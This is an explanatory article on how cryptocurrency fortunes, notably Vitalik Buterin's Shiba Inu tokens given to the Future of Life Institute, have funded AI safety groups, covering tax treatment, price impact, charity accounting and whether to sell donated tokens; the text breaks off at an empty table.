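# Cryptocurrency windfalls as a funding source for AI safety organizations

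## How crypto fortunes came to fund AI safety

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Donors fund much of this work, and since 2017 some of their money has come from cryptocurrency. Some of the crypto donors bought or built digital currencies early. One of them, Vitalik Buterin, also received a huge amount of a joke currency he hadn't asked for and gave much of it away.

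The largest known gift of this kind went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies. Several smaller ones went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organization in Berkeley, California, that has worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI since long before the subject drew wide attention. Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the crypto exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to make grants aimed at improving the long-term future, and it ended when FTX failed that November.

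### Tokens, wallets and coins

A cryptocurrency lives on a blockchain, a ledger of who holds what, which many computers keep in agreement without a bank in charge. A token is one unit on the ledger. US tax law uses the wider term "digital asset", and the IRS's *Frequently asked questions on digital asset transactions* treat these assets as property, not cash. A wallet stores keys, which are secret numbers the owner uses to authorize transfers, rather than the tokens themselves. Each wallet also has public addresses, and anyone who knows one can send tokens to it, even without the owner's consent.

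Ether (ETH) is the native token of Ethereum, the blockchain that Buterin invented and co-founded. Ethereum runs programs as well as payments, so outsiders can issue their own tokens on it. Some are governance tokens, which let their holders vote on how a project runs. Holders of one such token, Maker (MKR), governed MakerDAO, a project behind a stablecoin, which is a token designed to stay close to one dollar.

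Meme coins have little or no use beyond trading, and their price depends on attention. The best known is Dogecoin, a joke about a Shiba Inu dog, which Shiba Inu (SHIB) imitated on Ethereum. According to Stockhead's *Buterin recounts 'insanely crazy' Shiba Inu story*, Buterin put $25,000 into Dogecoin in 2014, made about $4 million and gave that to charity. His SHIB, by contrast, came from the coin's developers, who sent it to his public wallet hoping to advertise him as a holder.

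### What counts as a windfall

A crypto windfall is a gift that is large relative to the recipient's budget and made in tokens or from recently made crypto wealth. For example, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* reports that in 2021 an anonymous investor gave it 3,001 MKR tokens, which brought in $15.6 million, more than any earlier donor had given. The same person had given MIRI $1.01 million in Ether in 2017, when the whole AI safety field spent about $9 million a year.

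Some crypto donations are not windfalls. If someone who has held Bitcoin for a decade gives a charity the same dollar amount every year, the donor bears the risk of price swings and the charity can budget as it would with any other donor. A $200 token donation made through a website is too small to change anyone's plans. A grant from a crypto company's foundation makes the recipient depend on the company's solvency and reputation as well as on the market. Such a grant is a windfall only if it is large for the recipient and comes from a new fortune, and many FTX Future Fund grants met both conditions.

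### Why the donors and the cause found each other

Many of the people who grew rich on crypto read the same websites as the people who worried about AI. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Buterin said he had absorbed effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money, from LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and GiveWell. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started the LessWrong forum, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, and GiveWell rates charities. By the time the Shiba tokens arrived, Buterin "fully identified as EA". He had already discussed the AI safety and cryptoeconomics research communities side by side in Wiblin and Harris's *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods* (2019). Cryptoeconomics is the study of the incentives that keep a blockchain's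 participants honest.

Shared reading helps to explain why Buterin gave to AI safety groups, but it explains much less about the amounts. He told 80,000 Hours that he spread his 2021 gifts widely and that the largest share was related to global public health. He thought of a heavy focus on AI as a preference of effective altruists in Berkeley, whereas his own version of effective altruism came from the internet.

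Jaan Tallinn, the steadiest of the crypto-rich donors, made his first fortune as a co-founder of Skype. According to Kahn's (2020) Fortune profile, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, the Estonian programmer began to fear superhuman AI after investing early in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. He then co-founded FLI and funded MIRI. By 2020 he kept most of his personal wealth in crypto. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, he answered a reader who asked why a European gave so much in America. He said that when he took up AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford. The field was so small that a few rich donors could make a large difference.

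Temperament may also have played a part. People who put large sums into Bitcoin or Ethereum in the early years had backed an idea that most investors thought absurd, and some of them carried the habit into their giving. Buterin's gifts in 2021 included money for anti-aging research and for charter cities, which are new towns with their own rules. Jed McCaleb, who launched the early Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and co-founded the crypto companies Ripple and Stellar, has supported the B612 Foundation's work on dangerous asteroids, according to the foundation's *Jed McCaleb & Seemay Chou*. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few biographies, and many early holders have never donated to AI safety.

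The forum post *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion in Crypto*, written by someone with no connection to the people involved, reconstructs an attempt to ask Buterin for money. Between May 7 and 10, 2021, Greg Colbourn pointed out in an effective altruism Facebook group that Buterin's wallet held a huge sum in meme coins, and proposed suggesting to him that he cash out about $1 billion for the movement's causes. Luke Cockerham advised against tweeting at Buterin because traders would then expect a very large sale. Another member, Caleiro, wrote to Buterin's father, who gave a noncommittal reply. Buterin began donating on May 12.

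The timing is only weak evidence that the group influenced Buterin's gifts. Colbourn was unsure whether it could claim credit. Buterin has said he acted quickly because of the COVID-19 emergency in India and his fear that the coins would crash. He also already knew of MIRI, having previously given it more than $1 million, some of it in 2017. The post's list of his gifts omits the one to FLI, which mattered most to AI safety.

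### Why donors give tokens and do not sell them first

A donor can sell tokens and give the dollars, or give the tokens and let the charity sell them. Under US tax rules, giving the tokens is usually much better for both sides. A donor who sells first owes tax on the gain, which is the sale price minus the basis (roughly, what the donor paid). ThinkAdvisor's *IRS Updates Guidance on Virtual Currency Donations* (2020) reports the IRS's position that a donor of virtual currency recognizes no income, gain or loss. If the donor has held the tokens for more than a year, the IRS also generally allows a deduction from taxable income equal to their full market value on the day of the gift. Because the charity is tax-exempt, it can normally sell the tokens tax-free.

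Suppose a donor paid $50,000 for Ether that is now worth $1 million. In this example, the tax on long-term gains is 20%, each dollar of deduction saves the donor 35 cents of income tax, and the donor earns enough to use the whole deduction.

| | Sell, then give the cash | Give the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the $950,000 gain | $190,000 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $810,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Income tax the donor saves | $283,500 | $350,000 |

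The charity ends up with $190,000 more and the donor with $66,500 more, and the Treasury pays for both. In general, if *V* is the market value, *B* the basis and *g* the tax rate on gains, selling first costs the charity *g*(*V* − *B*). The advantage is therefore greatest for people who bought very early and paid very little.

Part of this logic holds outside the United States. Tallinn gave Faculty AI, a London company, 350 Ether in 2018 and 50 Bitcoin in 2020 for work on AI safety. He told Kahn he gave tokens because converting them into cash would have meant paying unnecessary capital gains tax, leaving him less to give.

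One condition of the US deduction has surprised donors. Gifts above $5,000 need a qualified appraisal, and above $500,000 the donor must include the appraisal with the tax return. Publicly traded shares are exempt because anyone can look up their price. Ether's price is just as easy to look up, but the exemption does not cover crypto, as Mondaq's *Crypto for charity* explains. The IRS's lawyers addressed this in a memorandum, Goldstein's *Qualified appraisal requirement for charitable contributions of cryptocurrency* (2023), which carries no weight as precedent but showed donors the agency's position. Someone who gives $1 million in Ether without an appraisal risks losing the whole deduction.

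The deduction also depends on the type of recipient. A Lathrop Gage client alert notes that a donor who gives appreciated crypto to a private foundation, which rich families usually use for giving, can deduct only the basis. In the example above, the deduction would shrink from $1 million to $50,000. This favors giving directly to public charities, which may have no experience holding tokens. A charity that sells the tokens within three years generally has to report the sale to the IRS and send the donor a copy of the report.

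Donors who have held tokens for a year or less can deduct only their basis or the market value, whichever is lower. Giving away tokens that have lost value rarely makes sense, because the donor forfeits a capital loss that could have reduced other taxes. The rules therefore favor giving after a long rise in price, when the charity has the most reason to worry about a fall.

### How much of the field's money comes from crypto

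It is hard to define who counts as a crypto donor, because crypto fortunes can be moved into other assets. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, is one example. Coinlive, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, traces early money to FTT, the token of the FTX exchange. Ruairi Donnelly, an FTX executive and co-founder of the charity, converted $562,000 of salary into 11.2 million FTT at five cents each. FTX granted the tokens to the charity at his request, and the charity made millions by selling them. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Macroscopic Ventures* adds that it invested in the first two large funding rounds of Anthropic, the AI company. Much of the money it gives away now may come more from those shares than from crypto.

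McCaleb's money is easier to trace, but it is harder to tell how much of it goes to each cause. He established a private foundation, the Navigation Fund, in November 2023, according to the forum's entry on *The Navigation Fund*. The entry cites a job advertisement from that year for someone to distribute $20 million annually for AI safety. The foundation also funds other causes, such as farm animal welfare, and held $1.3 billion at the end of 2024, according to the tax data in Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*. McCaleb has separately committed $1 billion to building brain-inspired, human-level AI, which is 50 times the annual amount advertised for AI safety.

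FLI has valued Buterin's 2021 gift at roughly $665 million. The lower figure in the table below, about $500 million, is what FLI reportedly got by converting the tokens. The evidence for that figure is weaker, since it comes from a news report, reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC, about what Buterin recalled in 2026.

| Donor | Origin of the money | One figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous investor | Ether and MKR | $15.6 million to MIRI, 2021 | MIRI |
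| Vitalik Buterin | SHIB | About $500 million converted by FLI from the 2021 gift | MEXC |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, then largely crypto | $51 million in grants, all causes, 2024 | Tallinn |
| Jed McCaleb | Ripple and Stellar | $35.1 million in grants, all causes, 2024 | Grantable |
| Macroscopic Ventures | FTT, later also Anthropic shares | About $30 million in grants, 2025 | *Macroscopic Ventures* |

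The FTX Future Fund was the most conspicuous crypto funder for a few months, but it made grants only in 2022, and the recent totals don't include them.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) has the fullest count of those totals, though its compiler warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money may appear twice. Its figures for 2025 add up to between $540 million and $555 million. Coefficient Giving, which spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, accounts for $400 million of that. Tallinn's main vehicle, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $35 million and Macroscopic gave $30 million, together about 12% of the total. If the Navigation Fund really spends $20 million a year on AI safety, including it raises that share to about 15%.

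These percentages are a little high. The grants listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* total $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted all 89 recipients and classified 86% of the money, or about $29.5 million, as going to AI.

The size of the field is a bigger uncertainty. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, in line with the bulletin. Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) counts only "strict" AI safety and starts from $220 million for 2025. The same $65 million would be about 30% of that total, but a fair comparison would also exclude grants that don't meet the strict definition from the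 $65 million.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts close to $1.8 billion in funding for 2026, with most of the growth coming from Coefficient Giving, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation. Macroscopic plans to give $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million, which together would be about 7% of a much larger total. Annual shares are a poor measure of the windfalls, though. Even at the lower figure of $500 million, FLI alone received nearly as much from Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens in 2021 as all the funders in the bulletin gave to AI safety in 2025.

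## The Shiba Inu gift: paper value and realized value

FLI valued Buterin's 2021 gift of Shiba Inu tokens at roughly $665 million and reportedly sold them for about $500 million. The first figure is the gift's paper value, the number of tokens multiplied by the last market price. The second is its realized value, what FLI received when it sold the tokens. For a gift of Ether the two are usually close, because so many people trade Ether that a sale of a few million dollars hardly moves the price. For a large share of a meme coin's supply, paper value can be 25 times realized value or more, and Buterin expected a gap of that size here.

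### From publicity stunt to donation

Shiba Inu's founder, who used the alias Ryoshi, launched the coin in August 2020 and gave Buterin half of the tokens. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, quote Ryoshi's "woofpaper", a joke version of the white papers in which crypto projects describe themselves. Ryoshi wrote that the coin would grow and survive as long as Buterin did not "rug us", meaning sell out and leave the other holders with the losses. The gift was a publicity stunt that worked best if Buterin left the tokens in his wallet, because then nobody could sell them. The makers of two other dog coins, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, also sent him about half their supply, according to Stockhead.

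Half the supply of SHIB, about 500 trillion tokens (Blockonomi, *Vitalik Buterin Details Disposal of 500 Trillion SHIB*), had a paper value of about $12 billion at mid-May 2021 prices.

Buterin feared a crash and wanted to sell the tokens before it came, but first he had to get access to them. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026), a report for the crypto news site CoinDesk, retells how he phoned his stepmother in Canada and had her read out a 78-digit number stored in his closet. He had to add it to a second 78-digit number on a paper in his backpack. Presumably the sum was the wallet's key, so a thief who found only one of the papers could not have opened the wallet.

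He then sold what he could for Ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell. Stockhead put his sales at $80 million, less than 1% of the $12 billion.

Buterin gave away much of what he couldn't sell. On May 12 he announced that he had sent more than 50 trillion SHIB and some other tokens to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund, now usually called CryptoRelief. Sandeep Nailwal, a developer of the Polygon network, had founded it that spring to buy medical supplies. ForkLog reports that Buterin also sent 49.3 trillion Akita Inu tokens, worth more than $400 million on paper, to Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. FLI also received SHIB, after showing Buterin a roadmap that covered all the major risk categories and work on peace and better public reasoning.

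Malwa, following a post Buterin wrote in March 2026, reports that Buterin split his remaining SHIB equally between CryptoRelief and FLI. Malwa gives no token count for FLI's half, but CryptoRelief received 50 trillion, a tenth of Buterin's original holding, so two equal halves would be only a fifth of it. Blockonomi reports that Buterin also burned SHIB (sent it to an address from which nobody can spend it), which Malwa doesn't mention. The SHIB he split was therefore probably what he had left after both the sales and the burn.

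### Why a large holding sells for less than the quoted price

A quoted price comes from the latest trade, which may have involved only a few hundred dollars, so it is a much better guide to the proceeds of a small sale than of a huge one. On an ordinary exchange, buyers post bids at various prices, and a big seller uses up the highest bids first and then has to accept lower ones. The fall in price that the sale causes is called price impact. Market depth is the amount of an asset that someone can sell before the price falls by a given percentage.

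Decentralized exchanges such as Uniswap, which is a set of programs running on Ethereum, work without posted bids. Traders deal with a pool that holds two assets, and in the simplest design a constant-product rule sets the price. Suppose the pool holds *X* tokens and *Y* dollars. (The second asset is often Ether, but dollars make the example easier to follow.) Leaving fees aside, every trade must keep the product *X* × *Y* the same. Someone who sells *x* tokens raises the pool's stock of tokens to *X* + *x*, so its stock of dollars has to fall to *XY*/(*X* + *x*). The seller receives the difference:

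*Y* − *XY*/(*X* + *x*) = *Y*·*x*/(*X* + *x*)

The price before the sale was *Y*/*X*, so the seller's tokens had a paper value of *xY*/*X*. The proceeds are *X*/(*X* + *x*) of that value. A person who sells as many tokens as the pool held before the sale therefore gets half of the tokens' paper value. However many tokens the seller has, the proceeds are always less than *Y*, the number of dollars in the pool.

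The table applies the formula to an invented pool of 1 trillion tokens and $20 million. The starting price is $0.00002 per token, close to SHIB's in mid-May 2021.

| Tokens sold | Paper value | Proceeds | Proceeds as share of paper value | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion | $2 million | $1.8 million | 91% | 17% |
| 1 trillion | $20 million | $10 million | 50% | 75% |
| 2 trillion | $40 million | $13.3 million | 33% | 89% |
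| 50 trillion | $1 billion | $19.6 million | 2% | over 99.9% |

Selling 2 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion doubles the paper value but adds only $3.3 million to the proceeds, because the first trillion has already cut the price by three-quarters. Doubling the number of tokens sold always less than doubles the proceeds. Selling 2*x* tokens brings in 2*Yx*/(*X* + 2*x*), which is less than twice *Yx*/(*X* + *x*) because its denominator is larger. This pool also has very little market depth, since selling about $200,000 worth of tokens lowers the price by 2%.

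The last row roughly matches Buterin's situation. According to Malwa, Buterin expected FLI to cash out $10 million to $25 million because SHIB's market was so thin. The formula gives about the same amount for a holding of this size if $10 million to $25 million is available to buy SHIB and no new buyers arrive.

The proceeds depend heavily on whether new buyers arrive between sales. Without them, ten sales of 0.1 trillion tokens leave the pool in the same state as one sale of 1 trillion and bring in the same $10 million. If buyers fully restore the pool after each sale, the ten sales bring in $18.2 million, and five hundred such sales would turn 50 trillion tokens into $909 million. Real markets fall somewhere between no recovery and full recovery, so any estimate of what a charity will get for a large holding of meme coins rests mostly on a guess about how many people will want to buy the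 coin over the following weeks.

The gift itself may have attracted some of them. McGregor and colleagues quote the coin's Twitter account, which welcomed the donation to CryptoRelief as a source of "invaluable legitimacy".

At first, though, the gift lowered the price. Because the blockchain is public, traders can watch a large wallet and react before its owner sells anything. In May 2021, SHIB fell 33% after the news of Buterin's gift to CryptoRelief, while the fund was still working out how to sell. Fortune (2021) reports that in November the co-founder of Elliptic, which traces crypto payments, counted four transfers of $695 million in SHIB leaving one early buyer's wallet in a single day.

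McGregor and colleagues report that the fall cut SHIB's market capitalization by nearly $4 billion, to $7.6 billion. Market capitalization is also a paper value, the last price multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation, so nobody had taken out $4 billion in cash. Some of the fall probably had other causes. Buterin had also been selling, and even Ether dropped 10% within 24 hours. But the other dog coins he gave away fell further than SHIB, Akita Inu by 44% and Dogelon Mars by 57%, which suggests that his disposals caused most of the decline.

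### How a charity books donated tokens

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 describe the usual American practice, in which a charity records a contribution as revenue at fair value when it receives it or when a donor promises it unconditionally. The fair value of an actively traded token holding is normally the market price times the number of tokens. US accounting rules generally do not let a holder apply a discount because its holding is too big for the market to absorb. A charity may therefore have to record far more revenue than it could raise by selling the tokens.

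If a charity receives tokens with a market value of $100 million and sells them a month later for $80 million, it books a $100 million contribution and then a $20 million loss on the sale, so its total revenue from the gift is $80 million. The loss appears even though the charity paid nothing for the tokens, because the accounts treat their value on the day of receipt as the purchase price.

Such a loss combines the effect of the charity's own selling with other market changes between the gift and the sale. If the price had doubled in that month, the charity might have reported a gain despite pushing the price down a long way by selling.

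The day of receipt also matters a great deal, because SHIB can lose a third of its value on one piece of news. The press valued the CryptoRelief gift of about 50 trillion SHIB and some other tokens at $1.2 billion, or around 2.4 thousandths of a cent per SHIB. If FLI received the same number of tokens, its valuation of about $665 million implies 1.3 thousandths of a cent per SHIB. Either FLI received fewer tokens than CryptoRelief, or it valued them after the price had dropped much further, or both.

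### What FLI received

FLI was tiny before the gift. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects the organization's tax returns, shows that it raised $481,825 in 2020, paid no salaries and ended the year with assets of $2.4 million. In 2021 it reported noncash gifts of $665,882,523, according to the data site Intellispect, which reproduces the return's main figures. Buterin's tokens must make up almost all of that total, because it is so close to FLI's own valuation of his gift. They were worth nearly 1,400 times what FLI had raised the year before.

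| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10–25 million | What Buterin expected FLI to cash out | Malwa |
| $665.9 million | Noncash gifts to FLI in 2021, valued at receipt | Intellispect |
| $670.5 million | All contributions to FLI in 2021 | ProPublica |
| −$123.6 million | Net loss on all FLI's asset sales in 2021 | ProPublica |
| $549.5 million | FLI's total revenue in 2021 | ProPublica |
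| About $500 million | What FLI cashed out, according to Buterin in 2026 | Malwa |

The three figures from ProPublica are consistent once investment income is included. Contributions of $670.5 million plus $2.6 million in investment income, minus the $123.6 million loss on sales, equal total revenue of $549.5 million. Total revenue slightly overstates the gift's realized value because it also includes $4.6 million in cash donations. Subtracting the loss on sales from the noncash gifts gives a better estimate of $542 million, or 81% of the value at receipt.

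That estimate rests on two assumptions. The first is that the whole loss came from the donated tokens. The revenue figures combine all of FLI's asset sales in one line, and by the end of the year FLI also held $335 million listed on the return as "other securities". Trading in those could have added to the loss or hidden part of it.

The other assumption is that FLI had sold all its tokens by December 31. Its balance sheet on that date included $123.9 million of "other assets". (The similarity to the $123.6 million loss looks like a coincidence.) Unsold tokens would naturally go under this entry because the balance sheet has no separate line for crypto, but it could equally be something else. If the whole $123.9 million was SHIB, still carried at its value on receipt, then FLI had sold tokens booked at $542 million for about $418 million and still had the rest to sell.

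Any leftover tokens were gone by the end of 2022, when the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* list only $28,400 of digital assets. They also show a $150.8 million loss on investments during that year, including falls in the value of investments that FLI had not sold. If leftover SHIB caused part of that loss, the final proceeds were below $542 million. They could hardly have been below $418 million, the total if the leftover tokens had brought in nothing. So if the 2021 loss came from the tokens, FLI realized between $418 million and $542 million, and Buterin's "about $500 million" is within that range.

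Buterin's other number, his guess of $10–25 million, is harder to check. He gave both numbers in a March 13, 2026 post quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. He was replying to people who linked him to FLI's policy work, some of which he disagreed with, so he had reason to stress that he had never meant to give so much. Still, his guess agrees with what market professionals were saying at the time of the gift. Kris Marszalek, then chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues in May 2021 that SHIB's market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens and that the real dollar amount was likely to be much lower than the headline figure.

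The gift was worth $665 million on the day the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received it, but about $500 million is the better figure for what FLI had available to spend. FLI initially promised only a small part of this in public, announcing a $25 million grants program and thanking Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community" for making it possible.

### How FLI sold the tokens

FLI cannot have sold all its SHIB in one trade against a single pool. Under the constant-product rule, a seller would need a pool with about $2.9 billion on the dollar side to get 81% of the paper value of $666 million of tokens. No pool can have been that large, because SHIB's entire market capitalization after the May fall was $7.6 billion, and most of that was paper value too. FLI must have sold in many pieces while new buyers kept arriving, or in several markets, or privately to large buyers, and it may have done all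 three.

The tax figures narrow down the timing only a little. If the 2021 loss came from SHIB, FLI sold a large part of its tokens between May and December of that year, at an average price below that on the day it received them. This would fit either a quick sale in the weeks after the gift, when the price was weak, or a slower one.

It is unclear who handled the sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page calls the gift "unconditional" but doesn't say how the tokens were converted to dollars. Malwa names no exchange, broker or buyer, and FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk's questions about the amount. FLI's 2021 return lists $78,046 in investment management fees, which is very little for half a billion dollars of sales but is weak evidence of who handled them. A trading firm that buys tokens in bulk usually makes its money by paying slightly less than the market price, and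 that discount would appear in the loss on sales, not in the fees.

Neither FLI's page nor Malwa's report mentions FTX or its sister company Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried had founded earlier, in connection with the sale. They are obvious candidates because they traded on a large scale in 2021 and Bankman-Fried moved in the same philanthropic circles as FLI's supporters. They may have had a role, but a shared interest in AI safety isn't evidence that they did.

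Anyone who knows FLI's wallet address can use the blockchain to follow the SHIB that left it and see whether it went to an address belonging to a known exchange or trading firm. The blockchain would not normally record the sale itself, because a centralized exchange matches buyers and sellers on its own private books. Only FLI or the firm it dealt with could then show what the tokens sold for.

### CryptoRelief's half

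CryptoRelief comes closest to a control case because it received the same coin from the same donor in the same year. It was an unlikely manager of such a large gift. It gave out $1.4 million worth of relief supplies between April 24 and May 13, 2021, and then its website began to list crypto holdings of more than $1 billion.

The fund had reasons to sell both quickly and slowly. India was recording more than 380,000 COVID-19 cases and 4,000 deaths a day, and hospitals were short of oxygen, so money would do far more good in May than in December. But a fast sale would have crashed the price. Marszalek advised selling slowly to avoid a panic. Nailwal publicly promised SHIB holders that the fund would act responsibly, and his colleague Punit Agarwal said it was looking for ways to use the money without harming small investors. Ketan Surana, a director of an Indian exchange, suggested that the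 fund could also pay willing suppliers directly in crypto. That would have left the fund with less to sell, but the suppliers would then have had to sell in the same thin market.

A spokesperson told McGregor and colleagues that the fund hoped to turn a "sizeable chunk" of the $1.2 billion into cash. Malwa reports that, according to Buterin, CryptoRelief raised about as much from its half as FLI did. Part of the money paid for medical infrastructure in India, and part went to Balvi, Buterin's research initiative.

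If CryptoRelief also raised about $500 million, it realized about 42% of its gift's headline value, while FLI realized about 75% of the value in its books. These percentages don't show which organization sold at better prices, because the starting values aren't comparable. CryptoRelief's $1.2 billion was a press estimate from around the day of the transfer and included other coins, while FLI's figure appears to reflect a lower price. With equal numbers of SHIB and equal proceeds, the two organizations would have sold at the same average price.

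The comparison suggests that Buterin underestimated the demand for SHIB. Two organizations with different advisers and obligations apparently both beat his forecast by a factor of 20 or more, even though each one's selling pushed down the price for the other. If only FLI had beaten it, exceptional skill or a single generous buyer might have been the reason. Together the two charities received about $1 billion from people buying the coin.

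## Selling donated tokens at once or holding them

Nobody could have sold FLI's Shiba Inu tokens in one day for anything near their market price. Most gifts of tokens are much easier to sell. A charity that receives $4 million in Ether can turn it into dollars the same afternoon, so it has to decide whether it should. It has four options:

- Sell on receipt, within hours or days, whatever the price.
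- Sell on a schedule, for example a twelfth of the tokens every month for a year.
- Hold the tokens as an investment, with no date for selling.
- Hold them because the donor made this a written condition of the gift.

Selling on a schedule gives the charity the average price over a period instead of the price on one day. That makes a very badly timed sale less likely, but it doesn't raise the expected price, and over a year of monthly sales an average of about half the gift remains exposed to price changes. The charity also has to fix the dates in advance, because skipping a month when the price looks low is a decision to hold.

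Advisers mostly recommend selling donated tokens on receipt. Pro Bono Partnership of Atlanta's *Accepting Cryptocurrency Donations* (2026), a legal guide for nonprofits, strongly recommends this because crypto is so volatile. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cryptocurrency Rules Are a Work in Progress* calls it the safest and easiest course for now and compares it to what charities already do with donated shares.

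### The argument for selling at once

Charities pay salaries and rent in dollars. MIRI spent $6.8 million in 2021, including $1.1 million on its premises, according to the tax data in Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. If it had kept its reserves in Ether, a bad month in the crypto market could have forced it to lay off researchers for reasons unrelated to their work. A charity with enough money for several years doesn't need to hold the final year's salaries in cash today, but that supports long-term investment in general, not keeping whichever token the donor happened to own.

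A charity also has no advantage in predicting prices. People who follow crypto closely disagree about the same token in the same week. *No Vitalik, No Problem* (Ngetich, 2023) describes how Buterin sold $580,000 of MKR after a MakerDAO co-founder proposed a new blockchain based on the code of Solana, a rival to Ethereum. Less than a week later, another large holder swapped 694 ETH for 1,010 MKR. A research nonprofit is unlikely to know which of them was right. But a charity that can't predict prices can't predict a fall either, so its inability to predict them is a reason to sell only if holding has some other drawback, such as risk.

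A charity should think about that risk differently from its donor because of taxes. The tax on gains gives an early investor a good reason to keep Ether, but a charity is exempt and pays only trading fees when it sells. For the charity, keeping $1 million of donated Ether is therefore almost the same as receiving $1 million in cash and spending it all on Ether, which few boards would do. I think this is the strongest part of the case for selling. The comparison applies for as long as the charity keeps the Ether, so it also answers the objection that there is no hurry to sell because the exemption will still be there next year.

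The last premise is that a charity shouldn't depend on a single volatile asset. Buterin's Ether and the anonymous donor's MKR were worth $20 million together when MIRI received them in 2021. MIRI's net assets at the end of 2020 were $9.6 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, so if it had kept both gifts, they would have made up about two-thirds of its wealth. Holding two tokens would hardly have reduced the risk, because MakerDAO runs on Ethereum and the prices of the two often fall together. The premise is much weaker for a small holding, and US law reflects that.

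### What the law requires

According to Nonprofit Issues' *New UPMIFA Sets Rules For Management of Charitable Funds*, 48 US states have adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a model law on how charities manage and invest their money. The act covers any fund that a charity holds exclusively for charitable purposes, so it applies to ordinary reserves as well as endowments. Those in charge must act in good faith and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

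The act doesn't ban crypto. The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 451.923*, for example, lets a charity invest in any kind of property unless another law forbids it, and requires its managers to judge each asset as part of the whole portfolio. This approach comes from modern portfolio theory, in which investors judge an asset mainly by how much it adds to the risk and return of everything they own. A charity can therefore be prudent in holding 2% of its reserves in a volatile token, even if holding 70% could be reckless.

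California's version, in Justia's *2012 California Codes* (2012), requires a charity to diversify a fund's investments unless it reasonably determines that, because of special circumstances, the fund's purposes are better served without diversification. The managers must also consider whether an asset has a special relationship or value to the charity's purposes. A land conservation group could use this to justify keeping a donated forest. An AI safety group would struggle to justify keeping Ether this way, because the asset has no clear connection to its work.

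Under UPMIFA, a charity must also "make and carry out decisions concerning the retention or disposition of the property" within a reasonable time after receiving it, in the wording of Oregon's version (Public.Law, *ORS 128.318*). A board that forgets about a wallet for two years breaks this rule even if the price doubles. But a charity can choose to hold tokens, and its board has a good chance of complying if it meets within a few weeks, compares the tokens with its other investments and records why it will keep, say, a tenth of them.

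A donor can change these rules in the gift instrument, the document that sets the terms of the gift. For example, a condition that the charity must keep the tokens for five years can override the duty to diversify. If the donor only mentions that wish in conversation, the board still has to make its own decision.

### The argument for holding

The main argument for holding donated tokens is that they may rise in value. CoinDesk's *2021 Annual Crypto Review* puts the 2021 gains at 407% for Ether and 60% for Bitcoin. A charity that received $1 million of Ether on January 1 of that year and sold it the same day missed a gain of about $4 million, which for many AI safety groups would have paid for years of work.

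Past gains are a biased guide to whether a charity should hold donated tokens. People become rich enough to make windfall gifts by owning tokens that went up, so charities tend to receive tokens with impressive histories and never see the ones that failed. Even Ether, one of the great successes, has been erratic. It traded above $3,000 early in 2026 and gained 71% in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Ether (ETH) Falls to $2,307.35 After a 2.26% Daily Decline* (2026). But on December 5 it closed at $1,328, its lowest close of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026* (2026).

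Donors' wishes are another reason to hold. Someone who made a fortune by refusing to sell may dislike seeing a charity sell immediately, and may give less next time. A charity can reasonably consider this, but a donor who still owns a lot of the token also benefits when the charity holds, because large sales push the price down. And a donor who wants a gift to last for years doesn't need the charity to keep the tokens. MIRI's MKR donor limited how much MIRI could spend each year, but MIRI was free to convert all the tokens to dollars first.

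The third argument is that a fast sale can lower the price, as it would have with FLI's SHIB. This is a strong reason to sell thinly traded tokens in pieces over days or months, but not to hold them for years, and it hardly applies to Ether. Even the market for MKR, which has only about a million tokens in existence, could absorb MIRI's 3,001.

### What a crash does to runway

Even if the expected growth is real, a board still has to ask how much of a loss the organization could survive. For example, a group that spends $250,000 a month and has $10 million in reserve, half in cash and half in tokens, has a runway of 40 months. If the token price falls by 70%, the $5 million in tokens becomes $1.5 million, which leaves a reserve of $6.5 million and a runway of 26 months.

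If tokens make up a share *s* of the reserve and their price falls by a fraction *d*, the runway falls by *s* × *d*. In this example that is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%.

| Share of reserve in tokens | Reserve after a 70% fall | Runway after the fall |
|---|---|---|
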